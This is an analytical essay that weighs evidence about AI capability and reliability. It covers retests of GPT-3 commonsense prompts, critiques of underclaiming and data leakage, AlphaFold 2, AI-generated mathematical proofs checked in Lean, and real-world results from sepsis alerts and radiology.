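Other commenters found that the warned model rejected sensible questions too. It answered "yo be real" when asked who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were and when given a multiplication with many decimal places. One commenter got much better answers by setting the software to choose the best of 20 attempts. The question about the world record for walking across the English Channel was a poor test. A man once walked through the tunnel underneath it, in about 11 hours according to one commenter, so "Nonsense", the answer in Sejnowski's slides, was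 arguably wrong.

Neither side's prompt settled what GPT-3 understood. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, handled Hofstadter's questions without any warning in the prompt, according to the same discussion, but such models still often made things up.

In a podcast interview posted in June 2023, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. A year earlier, he had thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but now he feared that something far more intelligent than people might arrive in perhaps five years, or perhaps twenty. The discussion *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* quotes him as saying that such an intelligence would be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". He also said that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had believed when he wrote his books.

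Hofstadter did change his mind, but less suddenly than it seemed. The same discussion quotes a book by Mitchell, who heard him tell a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified" of where AI was going. He also did not come to admire what the models wrote. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes an essay from that year in which he calls models such as GPT-4 "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because of the fakery they produce.

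### What happened when people reran the tests

Alexander's *My Bet* (2022), written after he agreed to a bet about image generators, describes what he saw as a recurring "hype cycle". A company releases an impressive AI. Somebody, usually Marcus, shows it fails at trivial tasks and says those tasks need true intelligence. A bigger model then does the tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

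To test this, Alexander put Marcus's old prompts to the latest version of GPT-3. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. For example, when two trophies were on a table and another was added, it counted three, where GPT-2 had counted five. Of six prompts from the *Technology Review* article that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four clearly right. Alexander gave it half a mark for the lawyer, who still went to court in a bathing suit but now recognised that this was not normal court attire, bringing the score to 4.5 out of six. He also tried a similar question alongside each prompt to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

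Davis objected that Alexander had retested only the failures. Suppose there are 100 prompts, and both the old and the new version have a 50% chance of getting any one of them right. The new version is no better at all. On average, this happens:

| Result with the old version | Prompts | Right with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 25 |
| Wrong | 50 | 25 |
| All prompts | 100 | 50 |

Someone who retests only the 50 failures finds that the new version has "fixed" 25 of them but misses the 25 prompts that used to work and now don't.

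In 2022, GPT-3 failed a prompt it had answered correctly in 2020. In the prompt, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020, but in 2022 it answered five. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran all 80 prompts and found that successes had risen from 45% in 2020 to 50%, while failures had fallen from 45% to 40%.

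The objection is serious for Alexander's second result. If each of the six answers had been a coin toss, a model with no improvement would still have got at least four right about a third of the time. His result on the GPT-2 prompts was better supported, and Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was an improvement on GPT-2.

But the full rerun was not much more informative about the newer GPT-3. With 80 prompts, chance alone typically moves the success rate by five to six points, so the results are consistent with either no improvement or a fairly large one. The marking was also severe. When a diner had no soup spoon, GPT-3 sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one, then added that if there were none, the diner could ask for a fork or a straw. Davis and Marcus marked this as a failure because of the fork. They noted that the new model's mistakes were subtler and that it lapsed into absurdity much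 less, but the success rate doesn't reflect this, because an association with cremation and an unnecessary fork each count as one failure.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that OpenAI's newer models got some of his examples right and were more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he argued that the test was whether the general problems had gone away, and that it was still easy to make the models fail at physical, social and practical reasoning. Davis had just shown that a popular new technique, ending a prompt with "Let's think step by step", could fail too. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the dead cow would be alive again in nine months.

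The example is good evidence that step-by-step prompting did not make GPT-3 reliable. It is weaker support for a "general weakness", because people looking for failures can find them even in a system that is usually right. Marcus offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would still find lots of failures. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts will find about 400 failures if the system is right 60% of the time, and about ten if it is right 99% of the time, which is still enough for an article. Marcus could therefore keep finding failures even if the system improved enormously. He partly allowed for this by predicting fewer howlers per attempt. The number of failures per attempt is a better measure, provided that nobody has chosen the prompts for being hard or left out the successes. Davis was open about selecting his results. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) describes his further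 results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and leaves out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 gave the right answer.

### Underclaiming

Months before this exchange, Bowman had warned that researchers were making AI sound weaker than it was. He called this underclaiming and gave examples from scientific papers.

Some papers cite old failures as if they were new. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang wrote a simple program that added text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The additions fooled the systems of the time but not people. The best system they studied fell from a score of 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on the original passages and 69 on the altered ones. Yet Bowman found later papers that cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

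He also looked at ten randomly chosen papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. He acknowledged that good analysis takes time, but a reader of this literature would compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of much older ones. On a set of pronoun puzzles in SuperGLUE, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

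Another kind of underclaiming involves adversarial test sets, which consist of questions that some chosen system got wrong. Suppose a model answers 9,900 out of 10,000 questions correctly, and a researcher makes a new test from the other 100. The model will score 0% on it, as would a model that got all 10,000 wrong. The score results from how the researcher chose the questions and doesn't measure ability. Similar models will also tend to do badly on the test. Bowman points out that one could build such a test against a careful person, since people often disagree about questions that call for judgement. He lists several papers, including *Stochastic Parrots*, that used scores on such tests as evidence about what models understand.

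The grape-juice collection was a mild case of the same thing, since Marcus and Davis had used AI Dungeon to filter it. They firmly discouraged using the collection to measure progress.

Bowman thought hype was harmful, and probably worse in corporate publicity and the press, but he also saw two practical risks in underrating current systems. If critics tell a company that its system does not understand language, and the company can see that the system works, it has little reason to listen when they say the system is also biased. Researchers who underrate current systems will also be slow to prepare for what better ones might do. The second concern has held up well, given how soon ChatGPT followed the arguments of June 2022.

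### Humanity's First Exam

One wrong answer disproves the claim that a system is always right. But it can't show that the system lacks an ability, because a second attempt or a different wording may succeed, as happened with the grape juice. A success after rewording is evidence of the ability, but it doesn't help a user who doesn't know the right wording. To tell a missing ability from an unreliable one, testers have to ask the same question many times and in several ways.

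In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, made by changing names, layout or other details without making the task harder. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

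The main score is the chance that a model gets 16 answers right out of 16, with four attempts at each of the four questions. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers in the six attempts at question $j$, the score for a family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}$$

where each of the four factors is the share of possible sets of four attempts in which all four are right. A model that makes one mistake in all 24 attempts has a single-try accuracy of 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts at the question it missed avoid the mistake, so its score for the family is 33%.

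| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Most of the failures do not look like missing abilities. A model that could not count objects should fail all four questions in a counting family. But when one of the 12 best models had trouble with a family, it usually had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts.

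GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong repeatedly, so asking it a second time would rarely help. If the mistakes were just bad luck, with an independent 97.8% chance of success on every attempt, it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

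Bowman's warning applies here, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. They kept a question only if at least one of a small panel of models had failed it, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. Astra's error rate of 2.2% therefore doesn't show how often it fails at everyday questions. The problem is smaller than in Bowman's extreme case, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the team finished collecting questions.

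The questions were also less trivial for people than the title suggests. Four people answered the original question in each family, and the team kept only those that at least three got right. People still answered the remaining questions correctly only 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 out of 16.

The remaining weakness is mostly in visual perception, which accounted for about 73% of the wrong answers, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Longer reasoning hardly helped with these errors. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its 16-out-of-16 score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. People, by contrast, did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning, much as Moravec's paradox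 would suggest.

Some of the old failures still occur. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed a crucial detail, or accepted a false premise. The first is a shortcut much like using grass to identify cows, and the second was Hofstadter's complaint about GPT-3. But people accept false premises too. When the researchers asked four people about an event that had never happened, three named a real treaty.

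## Results in science and mathematics

AlphaFold 2 was proponents' best evidence in 2021. It did well on a problem that specialists had worked on for fifty years, in a contest where no competitor could have seen the answers. A year later, two researchers showed that many other apparent successes of machine learning in science depended on faulty tests. Since 2025 the strongest evidence has come from mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

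### AlphaFold 2 and the CASP14 contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 researchers had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions with known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that even among human proteins, only 35% had an entry in the public database of structures, and many of those entries covered just a fragment of the protein.

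A program can't find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. A chain of 100 amino acids would need about $10^{52}$ years to reach the right shape by random search, yet most simple proteins fold within seconds.

AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on comparing a protein's sequence with those of evolutionarily related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close. The network combines many such clues and makes them geometrically consistent. For example, if amino acid A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. The network then places the amino acids in space and feeds the result back in to refine it. It learned to do this from structures that experimenters had published by April 2018.

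DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) describes how the contest works. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Competitors receive only the proteins' sequences and have three weeks to submit predicted structures.

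One measure of error is the typical distance between where the program puts each amino acid and where the experiment finds it, after laying one structure over the other as closely as possible:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - y_i \rVert^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the predicted position of amino acid $i$, $y_i$ is its measured position, and $n$ is the number of amino acids in the best-fitting 95% of the chain. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

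CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, scores predictions from 0 to 100, where 70 means roughly the right overall shape and 90 means the atomic details are right too. On the hardest proteins, which resemble no known structure, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median across all the proteins was 92.4.

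The organisers announced that DeepMind had "solved" the protein-folding problem. Bouatta and colleagues point out that there were several problems, and that AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how it folds or why it avoids getting stuck on the way. They compare the system to a powerful new experimental technique. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five of the roughly 100 proteins, and three of those five were parts of larger complexes. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, and was much lower for proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other kinds of protein.

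"Solved" was too strong for folding in general, but close to right for the shapes of single proteins. The system was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer proteins that did not closely resemble any in the training data. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, and these estimates tracked the real accuracy fairly well. GPT-3 gave users no comparable estimate of the reliability of its answers.

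### Data leakage

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, published in July 2022, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan describe the problem of data leakage. They define it as a false relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, which arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The model uses this relationship to do well on the test, but the relationship is absent when someone applies the model to the real problem.

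In one case, a study predicted which patients had high blood pressure from inputs that included whether they took drugs for it. Another study tested a model meant to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but the test used different images of patients from the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan also count the pneumonia networks that did badly on scans from new hospitals.

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 fields and counted 329 papers affected by leakage. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), gives a revised count of 294. In one review of neuropsychiatry, 53 of 100 papers had leakage. The total is a lower bound, because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. It doesn't show how common leakage is across science, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors.

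Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study was about predicting civil wars from facts such as a country's income and type of government. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The two researchers found 124 papers on the subject, of which 12 made predictions on separate test data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four claimed a large advantage for complex models.

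One common error was to fill in missing data using the outcome the model was meant to predict. For example, if a country's income is missing for a year in the test set, a program might estimate it from similar cases in the whole dataset, taking into account whether a war broke out. Poor countries have more wars, so if there was a war that year, the program fills in a low income. The model then uses that income to predict the war.

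When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in the four papers, the complex models' advantage over logistic regression almost disappeared. They measured performance by the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a war than to a randomly chosen case without one. In one paper, the complex model's lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01. In the other three, the complex models did no better than logistic regression. The errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

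These findings are compatible with AlphaFold 2's success. The civil-war researchers had the whole dataset, including the answers, while they built their models. DeepMind didn't have CASP's answers, so they could not leak into its system. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish contests like this, in which an independent party keeps the test data, from the research they criticise. They recommend that scientists adopt the same arrangement where they can.

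The AlphaFold 2 result deserves more trust than the war predictions because it was tested blind. The two problems also differ in ways that help explain why only one was solvable. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and the network had many thousands of examples to learn from. A country's statistics may not determine whether war breaks out, and examples are so rare that one of the 12 studies had only 11 new wars in its test data.

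The finding also wasn't specific to deep learning, since the complex models in the civil-war papers were mostly collections of decision trees, not neural networks. The study is strong evidence that scientists should distrust an impressive score from a test they designed and marked themselves, but it doesn't show that a larger language model would fail.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

Mathematics had given sceptics some of their stronger evidence. In 2022 Chinchilla did hardly better than guessing on high-school questions. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal, a result whose date forecasters had debated for years. Both models solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit and wrote their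 proofs in ordinary language. Olympiad officials marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

The Olympiad problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. But unlike an open problem, an Olympiad problem is set by people who know it has a fairly short solution.

In May 2026, a model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed on 1 August. On 6 October, the company released more than 370 results from an internal model.

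The best known was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Imagine a network of towns, each of which must get one of $k$ colours. Every road has a rule that matches each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. It is easy to find out whether some colouring obeys all the rules. Pick a colour for one town, and the rules fix the colours of all the towns connected to it. If that fails, try the next colour. The conjecture is about networks where no colouring is perfect. For any small $\varepsilon$, it holds that with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish

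- networks in which some colouring obeys at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules, from
- networks in which no colouring obeys more than a share $\varepsilon$.

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody has an efficient method, and most computer scientists think none exists. So in practice it can be impossible to tell even 99% from 1%. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that it follows that, for many optimisation problems, a standard technique already gives the best approximation that any efficient program can guarantee.

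Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him the model's proof felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", with results cited for no clear reason. But she also said it introduced a completely new construction.

Human researchers were not far behind. According to 虎嗅网's *MIT团队赶在OpenAI公布前发布唯一博弈猜想相关95页证明，AI数学研究优先权争议升温* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT had spent seven years on related problems and had recently proved a weaker result with two doctoral students when he heard rumours of the proof on 11 September. They posted their 95-page paper three days later, unpolished, so that OpenAI's announcement would not overshadow it.

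### The cost of multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing, including in neural networks. The textbook method for two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that two $2 \times 2$ matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so one can cut a large matrix into four blocks and use the trick again inside each multiplication. The cost $T(n)$ then satisfies

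$$T(n) = 7\,T(n/2) + c\,n^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T(n) \approx n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

where $c\,n^2$ is the cost of adding the blocks together. By 2026 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many expected it to be 2 in the end, since even writing out the answer takes $n^2$ steps.

OpenAI's October release included a method for multiplying matrices with exponent 9/4, or 2.25. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports an independent version by Rafael Pass. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes the method out explicitly. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the partial machine-checked proof that came with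 it.

For very large matrices, doubling the size multiplies the work by 8 with the textbook method, by 7 with Strassen's, by about 5.2 with the best method before October, and by about 4.8 with the new one. A lower exponent doesn't guarantee that a method is faster at the sizes people use, so the theorem may never speed up a neural network.

The proof is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only recombine what people have written. The text they learn from often expresses the hope that the exponent is 2, so a system that only continued that literature would have been unlikely to prove that it isn't.

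### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 25 primes up to 100. For larger limits $x$, a formula called $\mathrm{li}(x)$ estimates the count $\pi(x)$. Riemann conjectured that a related function, the zeta function, takes the value zero only at some well-understood points and on a single line. Mathematicians had already worked out what this would mean for the primes:

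$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \qquad \text{for } x \ge 2657$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Most of the October results had come from a single prompt each, but this one took months of expert-guided work, according to press coverage collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge chose the direction, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial idea late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

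There was no paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called a kernel checks each step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Their checks followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the week before:

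| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement really express the Riemann hypothesis? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got identical proof files |
| Does it prove that statement, and not a subtly altered one? | Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Several independently written kernels checked the whole proof |

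The last question mattered because Lean's official kernel had contained such a bug before. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) reports that the exported proof was a 61.6-gigabyte file, and that a kernel written in Rust took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to accept it, while another kernel, con-leche, took just over three minutes. 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) notes that Claude had written con-leche, but the result doesn't depend on it because the official kernel and several others also accepted the proof.

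This is stronger than ordinary peer review, in which a few referees read an argument and may miss something. On the day Alpöge released the proof, a 940-page draft by a human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, also appeared online. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours.

Mathematicians still lack an explanation. They read proofs partly for ideas they can use elsewhere, and extracting those ideas from 17 million lines may take years. Someone who thinks the purpose of mathematics is human understanding can accept the proof and still say that much of the work remains. That objection concerns the proof's usefulness, and does not support sceptics who doubted that such systems could find one.

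### How much of this is the checker

A model that works with Lean can make as many mistakes as it likes, because Lean rejects every faulty step. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of 100. In 500 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

and Lean can pick out the correct one. The combination of model and checker is then almost certain to succeed. If you ask the same model for a single proof without a checker, it will be wrong 99 times out of 100. Codex had a milder version of this gap in 2021.

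The October release gives some idea of how accurate the internal model was when Lean had not checked its work. The index *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) marks which results have Lean proofs and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." According to 虎嗅网, the release contained 722 manuscripts, and the next day OpenAI withdrew three and repaired 14 because of sign errors. Finding faults in 2.4% of the manuscripts within a day would be an excellent record for people working at that speed, but a reader who needs one particular result still has to know whether it is correct. The release also consists of successes, so it doesn't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, just as a list of GPT-3's blunders didn't show how often it was right.

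The theorems therefore settle the capability claim for mathematics in the proponents' favour. They support the reliability claim only where someone can check the answer easily. Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so a mistake in a legal brief, a diagnosis or a business plan can go unnoticed for months.

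## Systems in use: hospitals, roads and programming

Hospitals, carmakers and governments bought or built AI systems throughout the 2010s, so by 2022 people could compare some of the promises with experience. A system may do well in a test but be of little use at work, for instance because its users spend too long checking its output. It may also be very useful without replacing anyone, because most jobs include tasks it can't do. People arguing about radiologists, drivers and programmers often mistook a test result for proof of usefulness, or usefulness for proof that jobs would disappear.

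### Products that did not work

Michigan used a program called MIDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims, and it falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people it accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such cases to argue that people debating AI tended to skip the question of whether the products worked.

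"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" uses the term "functionality assumption" for the mistake of taking for granted that an AI system works, and finds it among critics of AI as well as salespeople. For example, people who audited hiring software usually checked that it selected members of protected groups at a high enough rate compared with everyone else, but rarely checked whether it picked good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would tend to pass such an audit.

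Raji and her co-authors selected 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, from a database of more than 800 that journalists had helped to compile. Some products were meant to do something impossible, such as infer criminality from a face. Others had design faults, or failed after release in conditions their makers had not foreseen. In other cases, the vendor had overstated what the product could do. New York's transport authority went ahead with facial recognition even though its pilot had a reported error rate of 100%.

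A collection of failures can't show what share of products fail. The researchers also included anything whose makers described it as AI, machine learning or "data-driven", and they note that many tools in public agencies are simple models with hand-written rules. The cases are therefore strong evidence that companies were selling products that did not work and calling them AI, but weak evidence about deep learning. Their practical advice holds for any technology, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

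### Models for diagnosing COVID-19

Medical AI researchers responded very quickly to the pandemic. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) had found 66 models by early April 2020. Forty-seven were for diagnosis, and the reported scores were often very high. Some models could apparently rank an infected patient above an uninfected one more than 99% of the time.

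Wynants and colleagues rated all 66 models at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use. One model, meant to identify severe illness in children, had a perfect score, but its developers had tested it on the same 105 children whose records they had used to build it. Eight of those children were severely ill.

A later review covered models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. The reviewers found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020, examined the 62 that passed their quality checks, and judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use. In 16 of the 62, the researchers had used pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five for comparison. A network can separate those X-rays from scans of adults with COVID-19 by learning to distinguish children from adults, the same kind of shortcut as the metal token. In 48 of the papers, the test data came from the same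 source as the training data, so the test would not have revealed such a shortcut.

The reviews showed that nobody could tell from the published scores whether the models' diagnoses were right or wrong. Most of the datasets were small, and researchers had assembled them in a hurry from whatever hospitals or volunteers had put online. Deep learning was clearly not ready to help in this emergency, but the reviews do not show what it could do with good data and more time.

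### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had evaluated it properly.

Andrew Wong and colleagues did so at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients that a test catches, was therefore

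$$\frac{843}{2552} \approx 33\%$$

The model also raised alerts for 6,971 of the stays, or 18%, so about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Doctors had already noticed many of the patients who did. Only 183 of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. Epic's results were probably also better because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model could get credit for predicting what they had worked out.

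Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. In each one, they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases, and then counted the false alarms. Their results and the earlier ones work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 visits or stays:

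| Model and place | Patients with sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 160 |
| New version, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 160 |
| New version, Oregon | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| New version, Emory (Atlanta) | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| New version, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

The top row is not strictly comparable with the others, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the second left out some patients who already had it on arrival. But Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the new version did better everywhere. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Its correct warnings typically came one to seven hours before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

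That could save lives, if nurses and doctors still respond to an alert after several false ones in a row. The study measured how accurate the alerts were, not whether patients did better because of them. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

Neither version of Epic's model is a neural network. The first used logistic regression, an old statistical method, and the second uses a collection of decision trees. The case therefore has no direct bearing on what larger networks could do, but it is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that products on sale were unreliable, and for the complaint that buyers did not check them.

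### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's remark

In his 2016 remark about deep learning, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he gave AI at most ten years to overtake them, so even his outer limit has now passed.

He had drawn a conclusion about a profession from a prediction about reading images. The economist Joshua Gans was at the talk. He and his colleagues had looked into what radiologists do, and he writes that they found the prediction compelling but did not think the advice to stop training radiologists obviously followed.

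The prediction about images has partly come true, though later than Hinton expected. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists at interpreting some kinds of image. By early 2026, American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three quarters of them for radiology. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that such systems worked mostly from the image alone, with little or no ability to interpret the patient's written history, which radiologists also use.

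It has been harder to make these abilities useful. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives the example of an AI tool that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans, where radiologists find 90%. If the two miss nodules independently of each other, the share that both miss is only

$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%$$

so together they could do far better than either alone. But this works only if the radiologist accepts the tool's correct findings and still reports the nodules that it missed. The tool will also mark some harmless spots, and the radiologist has to recognise those. In one study that Knowable Magazine describes, even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI gave them a wrong answer.

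Checking also takes time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz says that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to decide whether each detection is real. Less impressive tools may save more work. One company sells software that drafts the conclusions of a radiologist's report, and its co-founder told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the software saves close to an hour per shift. The figure comes from the vendor, but it is plausible, since radiologists can quickly see whether a summary matches the findings they have just dictated.

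Radiologists have not lost jobs to AI in numbers large enough to appear in the statistics. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number working in the United States has risen by about 10% in ten years, that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and that employers can't find enough of them. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiologist jobs will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

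Weaknesses of the technology are only part of the explanation. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Their caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and partly because AI has made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, however accurate the AI is.

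So the employment figures show that Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, but they are a poor measure of how well AI reads scans. In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had been talking only about image analysis. That fairly describes his prediction but not his advice, which would have made the present shortage much worse if medical schools had followed it.

### Driverless cars and rare situations

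Companies missed the dates they had promised for self-driving cars. Mitchell gives several examples in her paper. In 2015 the *Guardian* told readers they would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars on the road within a year.

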